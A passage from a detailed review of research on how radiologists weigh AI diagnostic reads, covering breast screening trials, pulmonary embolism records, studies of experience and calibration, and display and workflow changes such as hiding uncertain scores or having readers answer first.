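The online experiment also suggests a possible cause. Participants normally clicked a button to make their own draws, while their partner's appeared without a click. When their own draws also appeared without a click, the gap shrank to 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. Radiologists have to search a film to reach their own read, while the AI's number appears on the screen. That difference in effort might explain part of the neglect, though clicking a button is very different from reading an X-ray.

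## Do radiologists discount correct AI reads in real practice?

Agarwal and colleagues found automation neglect in an experiment where the radiologists' answers did not affect patient care. Screening programmes and hospitals that use AI have records of how radiologists responded to its reads when making real decisions. The clearest sign that they discount correct reads comes from ScreenTrustCAD, a breast screening trial in Stockholm.

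### Whose flag leads to a recall?

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit read each mammogram. Neither radiologist saw the other's read or the AI's. If any of the three flagged the examination, a panel of two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman. The panel could see the AI's score and the regions it had marked. The hospital's 11 breast radiologists, who had a median of 17 years' experience, took part.

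*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) later compared how the panels treated flags from different readers. It covers 54,991 women, 5,489 of whom went to consensus. The last column of the table is the positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who turned out to have cancer.

| Who flagged the examination | Examinations | Women recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
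|---|---|---|---|
| **One radiologist only** | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| **AI only** | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| **Two radiologists, not the AI** | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| **AI and one radiologist** | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25.0%) |
| **All three** | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34.2%) |

The panels recalled women three times as often after a flag from one radiologist as after a flag from the AI alone. Yet cancer was more than six times as common among the women recalled after an AI flag as among those recalled after a radiologist's flag.

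The panels gave the AI's flags some weight. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by one radiologist alone and 38.6% of those the AI had also flagged. But they recalled 57.2% when the second flag came from another radiologist, although that was much weaker evidence of cancer. Recall led to a cancer diagnosis in about 10% of all the women flagged by the AI and one radiologist, compared with 1.4% of those flagged by two radiologists but not the AI. Missed cancers are unlikely to explain this difference, because about a fifth of the 269 women the panels dismissed in the two-radiologist group would need to have had cancer to close the gap.

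In their original report, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that panels were inclined to dismiss an AI-only flag because they knew two colleagues had already read the images and found nothing suspicious. If so, the panels may have been trusting their colleagues too much, which has the same effect as trusting the AI too little.

### Averages and borderline cases

When a panel recalls few women and many of them have cancer, it may be recalling only the most obvious cases. If so, recalling more of the women flagged by AI would find more cancers. But the table shows only averages, and judging the panel's threshold for recall requires data on borderline cases.

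Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose risk of cancer is at least 3%. A radiologist flags 1,000 women, of whom 140 have a 3.5% risk and the rest almost none. The panel recalls 14% of them and finds cancer in 3.5% of those it recalls. The AI flags another 1,000 women, of whom 45 have a 22% risk and the rest almost none. The panel recalls 4.5% of them and finds cancer in 22% of those it recalls. These figures are very close to the Stockholm results, even though the panel applied the same threshold to everyone.

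Now suppose that another 100 women in the AI's group have a 10% risk, and the panel dismisses them all. The panel is then holding the AI to a stricter standard and missing about ten cancers, but the recall rates and cancer yields don't change, so the Stockholm figures are consistent with both cases.

The panels may have been too lenient with their colleagues' flags rather than too strict with the AI's. Only 3.4% of the women recalled after a single radiologist's flag had cancer, and the borderline women in that group probably had an even lower risk. Altogether, the panels recalled 623 women whom only radiologists had flagged and found 18 cancers among them.

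The panels dismissed 1,800 women whom only the AI had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues planned a 23-month follow-up to show how many of them later developed cancer. If more than about 60 already had a detectable cancer, the group's average risk was above 3.4%, and the panels must have been stricter with the AI. A smaller number would be harder to interpret, because the group could still include a few high-risk women among many low-risk ones.

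In an editorial on the 2025 analysis, Grimm (2025) also looks to longer follow-up to determine the false-negative rates, a much more cautious position than the title, *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*, suggests.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as acknowledging that the AI may have flagged signs less obvious to a radiologist. A panel that sees nothing wrong in the marked region has some reason to dismiss the mark. But in all 19 cancers that only the AI had flagged, its mark was in the right place.

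### AI alerts in Aberdeen and Germany

Readers in Aberdeen also dismissed most of the AI's flags, but they recorded their reasons. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that the AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared. After another look, the readers recalled 55 of them (4.1%) and found 11 cancers. Arbitrators had already reviewed and cleared four of these 11 women.

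The most common reason for dismissing a flag, given in 53.6% of cases, was that the breast looked much the same as on earlier mammograms. In another 30.2%, the reason was that the marked region had benign features. Both reasons are respectable, and earlier images can give readers evidence that a single examination can't.

About 63% of the reviews took 30 seconds or less. Most flags may have been easy to rule out, or readers may have dismissed them too quickly. Only follow-up of the women can show which.

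The reviews that took more than a minute were probably the harder ones. Readers recalled 24 women after these reviews, and four had cancer. One in six is a high yield for borderline cases, which might suggest that the threshold for recall was too strict, but this rests on only four cancers. Overall, a fifth of the women recalled because of the AI had cancer, about the same as for routine recalls at the centre. The Aberdeen results therefore don't show the gap between AI flags and human flags that appeared in Stockholm.

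German radiologists accepted AI alerts much more often. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a system in which radiologists read each mammogram first. If a radiologist called it normal but the AI classified it as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw (48%). The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

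The German alerts were also much rarer and more often right. They appeared in 0.9% of examinations in the AI group, whereas the AI flagged 3.4% of women in Stockholm and 12.4% in Aberdeen whom human readers had cleared. About 9% of the German alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about 1% of the AI-only flags in the other two programmes, so it is reasonable for radiologists to accept the German alerts more often.

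The comparison isn't exact. The German alert appeared when one radiologist had called the mammogram normal, but the other may already have flagged it, so double reading would have found some of the 204 cancers without the alert. The radiologists also chose when to use the AI viewer, and those who used it most may already have trusted it more. Nobody knows how many of the 1,156 alerts the radiologists rejected were correct.

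### Correct flags that arbitrators overruled

The British study by Warren and colleagues could count cancers among the women who were dismissed because the researchers knew who was later diagnosed. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes how the study's arbitration worked. From an initial 50,000 women, 8,732 cases went to arbitration, where 22 accredited readers worked in pairs. In the standard arm, they saw the opinions of two human readers. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion, the AI's opinion and the regions the AI had marked.

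The AI arm performed about as well overall as the standard arm. The arbitrators removed many false positives, but they also overruled correct AI recall recommendations for 93 women with cancer. Most of these cancers were diagnosed between screening rounds (interval cancers) or at the next round.

Arbitration seems to have discarded about two cancers per 1,000 women (93 among the 45,602 analysed). That is close to the AI's lead of 1.8 per 1,000 over the first human reader in a companion study of 115,973 women, where the AI alone detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 and the reader detected 7.54. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different samples.

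In the standard arm, arbitrators also dismissed some cancers that human readers had correctly flagged. The 93 cases therefore show that arbitrators dismiss some cancers the AI correctly flags, but not that they are more likely to dismiss a correct flag from the AI than one from a colleague. To test that, we would need to compare how often they dismissed AI and human flags on cancers that were equally hard to see.

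It's also unclear how many of the 93 decisions were mistakes at the time. A cancer diagnosed two or three years later may have been barely visible on the original mammogram, and an arbitrator who recalled every woman with such faint signs would recall a great many healthy women. The study's main measure also counted cancers by woman, so a recommendation to recall could be correct even if the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator could therefore have correctly dismissed the AI's mark but still failed to recall a woman with cancer.

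Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers often attributed the overruled cases to confusion about the AI's approach. This is different from distrust, because an arbitrator may consider the AI generally reliable and still not understand why it marked a particular patch of tissue. According to the same report, arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. This gives arbitrators many more doubtful flags to sort through and may make them quicker to dismiss the next one.

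The arbitrators' decisions affected no patients, so this study is really a large, realistic experiment. The radiologist Fiona Gilbert, quoted by Dara O'Hare in a piece for Imperial College London, expects the study to help a British trial called EDITH decide how to handle women whom the AI flags but a human reader considers healthy. EDITH will compare AI tools at 30 sites.

### Blood clots in the lungs

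Hospital records from the United States cover a longer period and suggest that radiologists accept AI reads much more. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines CT scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Between August 2019 and July 2022, eight sites in one health system introduced an AI that labels each scan as showing a clot or not. When the AI finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with a heatmap.

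The records cover 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists, but they start in 2012, long before the AI was in use. Only 53,880 of the scans have an AI read, and 187 of the radiologists worked in the period with AI. On average, these 187 agreed with 97% of the AI's negative reads and 84% of its positive ones.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative AI reads more readily than positive ones. That would resemble Taib's mammography experiment, where missing marks misled readers but false marks didn't. But a gap like this can appear even if radiologists ignore the AI.

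In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a clot. The AI detects 95% of the clots and wrongly flags 1.5% of the patients without one. A radiologist who never looks at the AI's output has the same detection and false-alarm rates, and the two make their mistakes independently. The AI flags about 108 patients, and the radiologist also finds a clot in about 90 of them, or 83%. Among the patients the AI doesn't flag, the two agree on 98%.

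The invented radiologist's agreement rates nearly match the real ones. Most patients have no clot, so two competent readers will agree on nearly all the negative scans, while a few errors greatly change the agreement rate on the small number of positive ones. In the hospital records, the AI alone found a clot in 1.7% of scans, and the radiologist alone found one in 1.6%.

### Learning or deference?

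The fall in rejections over time is harder to explain without the AI. Radiologists rejected about 30% of its positive reads in the first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its negative reads throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three possible explanations. Radiologists may have seen how patients fared and learned that the AI was usually right. They may have become less critical and deferred to it, which is automation bias in the medical sense. Or they may have worried about legal liability if they overruled the AI and missed a clot.

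A lower rejection rate fits all three. Suppose that 88 of every 100 flags are right and 12 are wrong. In the first year, radiologists reject all 12 wrong flags and 18 right ones. In the second year, they reject only 12 flags, so the rejection rate falls from 30% to 12%. If those are the 12 wrong flags, the radiologists now judge every flag correctly. If they are two wrong flags and ten right ones, the radiologists now accept ten false alarms that they used to catch, and still miss ten clots that the AI found.

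To tell these cases apart, researchers would need an independent diagnosis for each scan, such as a verdict from experts who hadn't seen the AI read. The hospital records contain only the AI's read and the radiologist's report. Without an independent diagnosis, researchers also can't tell whether rejecting 16% of positive reads is too much or too little, since that rate could be right if 16% of those reads were false alarms.

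The later figures also come from a different mix of hospitals and radiologists, because five of the eight sites introduced the AI between July 2020 and July 2022. The developer improved the software's interface too, although the core system stayed much the same.

If radiologists had simply accepted more of the same flags, they should have diagnosed more clots. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so an 18-point fall in rejections would add roughly two diagnoses per 100 scans. The share of scans with a diagnosis showed no clear change, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a rise of that size could easily have gone unnoticed.

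The overall trend also hides large differences between radiologists. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected almost none of the AI's positive reads, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. Some of this spread must be chance, because the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans had a median of only seven each. Many of them would have seen at most one positive AI read, so a single disagreement could give someone a rejection rate of 100%.

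Radiologists who agree with the AI equally often may use it differently. Radiologists could move the cursor over an alert to see the AI's key image. Those who rarely did so, for about 8% of alerts, agreed with 81% of positive reads. Those who did so most often, for about 45%, also agreed with 81%, while those in between, at 26%, agreed with 91%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group relied on their own judgement instead of the AI, while the most frequent users examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. This is plausible, but the records don't show what the radiologists were thinking.

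### What later scans can tell us

A second scan might show whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first, but only 3.8% of patients had another within 30 days. Going by the reported percentages, the radiologist had rejected the AI's positive read of the first scan in 26 of these patients. On the second scan, both found a clot in eight of them, and neither found one in 17. The percentages also imply that in 48 patients the radiologist had diagnosed a clot on the first scan and the AI hadn't. On the second scan, neither found a clot in 26 of those 48, and the radiologist alone found one again in 15.

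The eight patients may have had clots that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, or the clots may have formed after the first scan. Some of the 26 patients whose second scan was clear may have had a clot that dissolved with treatment. Doctors also chose whom to scan again, presumably patients who still worried them, so these patients aren't typical.

Death rates don't settle the question either. The researchers describe them as roughly unchanged, although the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% before the AI to 5.1% with it. The mix of patients also changed, as emergency departments ordered 75% of the scans, up from 56%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate how the AI affected diagnostic skill and patients' health, using its staggered introduction and the nearly random assignment of patients to radiologists.

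## Do experience, skill or self-knowledge protect a radiologist?

Radiologists who work with the same AI can use it very differently. In the hospital records on lung clots, some rejected almost none of the AI's positive reads and others about half. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated separate weights for each radiologist in their belief-updating model. The weights centre close to the group's averages, 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for the radiologist's own, but they still vary between radiologists after a correction that pulls noisy estimates towards the mean.

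Suppose a radiologist gives a patient a 5% chance of disease, and the AI read has a likelihood ratio of 20. If the radiologist gives their own read full weight, they end up at 7% with a weight of 0.1 on the AI read and 19% with a weight of 0.5. But a higher weight also does more harm when the radiologist has misjudged what the AI's figure means. Experience, diagnostic skill and an accurate sense of one's own reliability might each help explain who uses AI well.

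### Experience

A brain aneurysm is a bulge in an artery wall that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms on 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system's marks and once without. They used the AI for half the scans in each session, so practice can't easily explain the results.

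On ten of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless, such as a loop in an artery. The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (certainly no aneurysm) to 4 (certainly an aneurysm). The table shows how they rated the wrongly marked places, counting a 1 as "unremarkable". Each group had three radiologists, so each percentage comes from 30 ratings.

| Radiologists' experience | "Unremarkable" without AI | "Unremarkable" with AI | Follow-up MRIs without AI | Follow-up MRIs with AI |
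|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 | 21 |
| **Moderately experienced** | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 | 9 |
| **Very experienced** | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 | 6 |

The inexperienced readers were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology. They became more suspicious of these places than the specialists only after they saw the AI's marks. Some may only have become less certain, moving from "certainly not" to "likely not" without making a wrong diagnosis. Their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, which could be chance with so few readings. But they recommended more than twice as many follow-up scans.

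The residents also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with its help, while the very experienced readers improved from 94% to 97%.

Sánchez notes that experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions in Dratsch's mammography experiment but didn't remove it. This protection was weaker than in Kim and colleagues' study, possibly because that study tested only false alarms. Taib's experienced mammogram readers also resisted false marks, but they missed many cancers that the AI hadn't marked. Many of the aneurysm readers said they trusted the software to be highly sensitive and showed little concern about what it might miss, which could lead them to overlook aneurysms it doesn't mark.

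A mark on an artery is also easier to check than a BI-RADS category. The mark points to a particular structure, which a neuroradiologist can recognise as a loop or a small branch. The category is a graded opinion about a whole breast, and the boundaries between neighbouring categories are not sharp.

Three very experienced readers are also too few to support a strong conclusion, since a single suggestible reader could have changed the bottom row of the table. All three were certified neuroradiologists, so their specialty may have protected them more than their years of practice. Two senior neuroradiologists had set the reference answers from the same images, which perhaps favours readers trained to see them the same way.

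A simulation with trainees suggests that training in breast imaging helps protect against misleading AI output. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), such output nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant breast cases, while the accuracy of advanced residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation stayed about the same. The misleading estimates for cancers were presumably too low, so this is some evidence that training can protect against false reassurance as well as false alarms. However, the early-stage residents chose the right BI-RADS category for only 44% of the malignant cases even when the AI was right, so they had little knowledge to draw on when it was wrong.

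In a clinic, radiologists may follow up an AI finding even when they know it is wrong. Two of Kim's readers said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a finding they doubted. Kim and colleagues calculate that if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in nine of the AI's positive findings would be real.

### Skill

Other studies have also found that AI helps less experienced readers most. The review *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* covered 13 studies with results for individual readers, and several showed this pattern. But many of them had only one reader at a given level of experience.

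In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger group, 140 of the radiologists in the Collab-CXR chest X-ray data. Their experience ranged from one year to 45, according to the article's *Reporting Summary* (Rajpurkar, 2024). The researchers measured each radiologist's error as the average distance, in percentage points, between the radiologist's probabilities and the expert panel's. The AI's effect ranged from increasing a radiologist's error by 1.3 points to reducing it by 1.4.

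Years of practice, a specialty in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists gained. A model that combined the three did no better. The radiologists predicted to gain less improved by 0.09 points, and those predicted to gain more improved by 0.07. The margins of error are about 0.3 points either way, so a modest difference is still possible.

This result doesn't contradict the aneurysm study, because Yu and colleagues measured the overall gain from AI, not resistance to its mistakes. Experienced radiologists could be better at rejecting wrong reads but benefit less from correct ones, and the two effects would offset each other.

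Radiologists' accuracy without AI also did not reliably predict how much they gained from it, although a careless analysis would have suggested that it did. Suppose two radiologists both have a true average error of 10 points, and the AI makes no difference to either. On the unaided films, one is unlucky and has an error of 12, while the other is lucky and has an error of 8. With AI, both have an error of 10. The first then appears to be a weaker radiologist who gained two points from the AI, and the second a stronger one who lost two.

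This is regression to the mean, and it occurs whenever researchers use the same unaided reads to measure both skill and benefit. If luck accounts for 30% of the variation in radiologists' measured error, each extra point of measured error will seem to add 0.3 points of benefit, even if skill has no effect on benefit. When Yu and colleagues deliberately analysed the data this way, they found a highly significant slope of 0.31.

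To avoid this problem, the researchers measured each radiologist's gain on one patient and skill on all the others, so that a lucky guess about one patient couldn't affect both numbers. The slope relating gain to skill was then no longer statistically significant. Some earlier reports that weak readers gain most may reflect the same problem, though it can't explain the results of studies that sorted readers by years of practice.

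More skilled radiologists still get better results when they use AI. Those who made the smallest errors when reading alone had an average error of about 8 points with AI, compared with about 15 for those who made the largest.

The size of the AI's error predicted its effect on radiologists better than any of these traits did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the panel's, it reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, it increased their error by 16.8 points, although this happened in only 371 assessments. Yu and colleagues conclude that radiologists have trouble telling accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones. They also warn that hard films could explain some of this pattern, since the AI's errors aren't spread randomly across patients.

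### Self-knowledge

People who know how reliable they are should have a better idea of when to defer to an AI. Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested this on 732 members of the public in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024; published in *Management Science* in 2026). Participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. A randomly chosen 493 of them saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

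The researchers converted each probability to a yes or a no, using 50% as the cutoff. Accuracy is the share of these answers that were right, and confidence is the probability a participant gave to the answer they chose. Someone who says 20% has answered "no" with 80% confidence. Calibration is the gap between average confidence and average accuracy, and a smaller gap is better. Nearly 80% of participants were overconfident, and average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.6 percentage points.

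The AI raised accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from about 65%. Among equally accurate people, those whose calibration (how well their confidence matched their accuracy) was one standard deviation better gained 1.4 points more. People who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 2.2 points less than others with the same calibration. People with low accuracy who knew it gained nearly 10 points.

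In the online appendix to the published article, Caplin and colleagues report that the AI raised accuracy by 13.6 points on photographs it got right and lowered it by 17.4 on those it got wrong. The more overconfident people were, the less they gained from correct advice. Less confident people seemed to lose more from wrong advice, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Guessing ages differs greatly from reading X-rays, so Martin, one of the researchers on the age-guessing study, applied the same measures to all 227 radiologists in Collab-CXR. Like Yu and colleagues, Martin measured each radiologist's traits on patients other than the one used to measure the gain from AI. The AI raised accuracy by 0.52 points on average. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.49 points more. Among equally calibrated radiologists,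 those whose accuracy was one standard deviation higher gained 0.69 points less.

These differences are small. Each radiologist answered 15 yes-or-no questions per patient, so 0.49 points amounts to one more correct answer for about every 14 patients.

Calibration alone did not predict how much radiologists gained from the AI (a difference of −0.01 points), because well-calibrated radiologists also tend to be accurate, and accurate radiologists gain less. Martin's estimates imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between accuracy and calibration. A hospital that gave AI to its best-calibrated radiologists would therefore be choosing many who had little to gain. Agarwal and colleagues cite Martin as finding that better-calibrated radiologists gain more, but omit that this holds only among equally accurate radiologists.

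Because the traits are so closely linked, their separate effects are also hard to estimate. The estimates depend heavily on the minority of radiologists who are strong on one trait and weak on the other. The table shows how the estimates change with the sample and the method. Asterisks mark estimates that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Sample or method | Difference in gain with better calibration | Difference in gain with higher accuracy |
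|---|---|---|
| **All 227 radiologists** | +0.49* | −0.69* |
| **Design 1 (159)** | +0.48 | −0.75 |
| **Design 2 (33)** | +0.15 | −0.41* |
| **Design 3 (35)** | +0.81* | −0.70 |
| **Subsample of 140** | +0.34 | −0.43 |
| **Only reads with clinical history** | +0.26 | −0.51* |
| **Calibration measured in ten probability bands** | +0.36 | −0.66* |

The signs of the estimates never change, which is encouraging, and smaller samples naturally produce fewer significant results. But the calibration result is strongest in the third design, where the radiologists always saw the AI on their second look at a film. Those who knew their limits may have made better use of the second look rather than of the AI. The result is much weaker in the second design, which randomized the order. Neither trait is significant in the subsample of 140, which is Martin's attempt to match the radiologists whom Yu and colleagues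 studied.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of skill when most findings are rare, because a "less accurate" radiologist may often just raise too many false alarms. The AI's low probabilities could reduce those false alarms without the radiologist having to judge when to trust them.

Even a firmer result would show only an association between calibration and better use of AI. Caplin and colleagues randomly assigned access to the AI, and Agarwal and colleagues varied each radiologist's access, but nobody assigned calibration. Radiologists who know how often they are right may also be more careful, more used to thinking in probabilities or more likely to work where they hear how their patients fared. Any of these could help them use AI. Martin's analysis was also not preregistered.

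*Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, quotes Martin as saying that calibration is a skill that short training can improve. Neither study trained anyone, so it is unknown whether radiologists who learned to judge their own accuracy better would gain more from the AI.

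## Which changes to display or workflow reduce the errors?

Boxes and example images did little to stop radiologists from following wrong AI reads of chest X-rays. Hospitals can also make larger changes, such as hiding some AI reads, showing them later or letting the AI decide some cases alone. Any change that makes radiologists follow fewer wrong reads may also make them follow fewer correct ones, so a fair test has to measure both.

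### Hiding some AI reads

In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI's uncertain reads did harm, so an obvious remedy is to hide them. In this approach, which computer scientists call selective prediction, the system shows a read when it is likely to help and otherwise leaves the decision to the doctor. Most evaluations of it are simulations, which assume that a doctor who knows the AI has withheld its read behaves like one who has no AI.

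Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians. They weren't radiologists, though each case included a chest X-ray. The patients were short of breath because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or some combination, and each condition has its own standard treatment.

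Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly chose 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of any scores likely to mislead them. The table covers only those scores.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct treatment decisions** | 62% | 50% | 55% |
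| **Treated a condition the patient didn't have** | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Failed to treat a condition the patient had** | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores removed the harm from false alarms but none of the harm from false reassurance. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing score to mean the condition was absent, much as mammogram readers may have done with missing marks. Clinicians may also have settled on whichever conditions still had a visible score. That would matter for chest X-ray systems, which usually report on many conditions at once.

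The overall benefit is uncertain because the researchers compared each group with the cases done without AI and didn't compare the groups with each other. Everyone also did the cases without AI first, and nobody did all nine cases without AI, so tiredness could have contributed to the rise in missed treatment.

However, the experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to choose which scores to hide. About 89% of the hidden scores were wrong. A system in clinical use wouldn't have those diagnoses, so it would probably hide many more correct scores.

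Whether to hide an AI's output also depends on how good the AI is. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) mathematically models people who double-count the evidence they share with an AI. In the model, people always gain from seeing the AI's output if there is little overlap in evidence. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes them worse, so hiding its output is best, but a strong enough AI helps them more than the double-counting hurts. In a simulation in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, hiding poor predictions helped when the human was more accurate than the AI, but showing every prediction was better when the AI was more accurate.

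### Answering before seeing the AI

To try to keep radiologists from following wrong AI reads, a hospital could instead require them to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight gave a provisional answer for every finding, then saw the AI's output and could change their answers.

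| | AI shown from the start | Provisional answer first |
|---|---|---|
| **Reported a finding the AI had flagged** | 71% | 65% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was right** | 96% | 94% |
| **Accuracy when the AI was wrong** | 62% | 66% |
| **Median time per image** | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree, because the diagnostic standard was a majority vote of 10 to 13 radiologists. Readers who answered first did slightly better when the AI was wrong and slightly worse when it was right. Both differences could be due to chance, but we would expect them if answering first just made readers rely less on the AI.

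The eight readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers. Their final answers still differed from the AI's on about 11% of findings. The readers were right 90% of the time and the AI 94%, so the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the disagreements. Answering first therefore left these readers rejecting a lot of correct advice.

Answering first didn't take longer, which surprised the researchers. But readers' average times ranged from just over a minute per image to more than six, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected in a group of 19. Readers who answered first also rated the AI as less useful.

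The same experiment suggests that the way an AI read is displayed affects how readers use it. The screen showed a red triangle beside any finding the AI was at least 60% confident in. Readers who saw the AI from the start reported 20% of the findings just below this cut-off and 48% of those just above it, although the AI's confidence was almost the same. Readers who gave their own answers before seeing the AI reported 25% and 40%. They rarely changed those answers afterwards, so most of the difference between their two rates probably came from the images. The larger difference in the first group suggests that the triangle swayed readers more than the confidence score did, but Fogliato and colleagues didn't test a display without the triangle.

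Experiments with human patients' images give little reason to expect fewer errors when radiologists answer before seeing the AI's output. In Pesapane's study, altered AI categories misled mammogram readers about as often when they answered first as when they saw the category first. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI was also not clearly more useful when radiologists answered first. The Stockholm screening panels considered the AI's flags after two colleagues had cleared the women, and they dismissed nearly all of the flags.

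Time pressure may matter as much as order. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon an answer they had got right alone. This was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting errors were larger because the experts relied on the AI more. A hospital that introduces AI to speed up reading could therefore make the AI's mistakes more harmful.

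### Saying where an opinion came from

A simpler change to the display is to tell a second reader whether the first opinion came from an AI or a colleague. The experiment in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* showed the source of the first reader's marks in a randomly selected half of cases. The marks themselves looked the same in every case.

The four second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source and in 13.6% when they didn't. Knowing the source also raised the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%. This is one of the more encouraging results for a display change, but it comes from only four readers and a test set in which more than a third of the women had cancer.

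The label may also lead second readers to dismiss correct AI marks. Second readers dismissed 13 of the 316 cancers that a first reader had correctly marked, and according to the article's abstract, the AI had marked all 13. If that is right, they dismissed no correct marks from colleagues. The article doesn't report how many of the 13 dismissals occurred when the screen named the AI.

Extra suspicion also helped here because the AI raised so many false alarms. Its specificity was 71.5%, compared with 84.5% for the human first readers. The researchers estimate that, at a normal cancer rate, using this AI as the first reader would raise recalls from 168 to 208 per 1,000 women and lower sensitivity from 90.7% to 85.2%. Readers who became equally suspicious of a more specific AI could become less accurate overall.

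### Dividing the cases

A more radical solution is to stop asking radiologists to combine the AI's read with their own in every case. Agarwal and colleagues used their chest X-ray data to work out who should decide each case: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the AI's read. The first two options could avoid both errors, because no radiologist sees an AI read that they could wrongly follow or discount.

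The choice depends only on the AI's probability. For each probability, the researchers estimated how often each of the three options would lead to a mistake and how much those mistakes would cost. They counted a false alarm as half as costly as a miss and added $10 per patient for a radiologist's time. The policy picks the option with the lowest total cost.

Suppose that a miss costs $1,000. The figures below are invented and show the average cost per patient, including the radiologist's $10.

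| Who decides | AI's probability is 3% | AI's probability is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| **AI alone** | $30 | $300 |
| **Radiologist alone** | $50 | $210 |
| **Radiologist with AI** | $45 | $250 |

At 3%, seeing the AI's read helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does better still and costs nothing to run. At 40%, the radiologist alone does better than the AI, and seeing the AI's read makes the radiologist worse. A radiologist with AI comes second both times, so the policy never uses that combination. If a miss cost only $50, the policy would leave both cases to the AI, because no improvement in accuracy would be worth the radiologist's $10.

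The real results for airspace opacity follow this pattern. The AI decides almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists read more cases, but even when a miss is extremely costly they read only about 51%, mostly without AI. The most accurate version of the policy makes fewer costly mistakes and saves $4.90 per patient in reading time compared with radiologists reading every case alone.

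If radiologists combined the two reads correctly, the best policy would send many more cases to radiologists with AI. With each miss valued at $10,000, the AI would decide only 21% of cases alone, mainly because a radiologist would reach the same decision anyway. The case for separating radiologists from the AI therefore depends on radiologists giving its evidence too little weight and not allowing for the overlap between the two reads. The best policy would change if training could correct those mistakes.

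The 51% figure may not hold in a hospital, because the analysis considers one condition at a time. An X-ray that the AI could safely clear for an opacity may still need a radiologist to look for a broken rib, in which case the hospital saves little time. The results also depend on the expert panel's verdicts, and nobody has tried the policy on new patients.

### When people see only some of the cases

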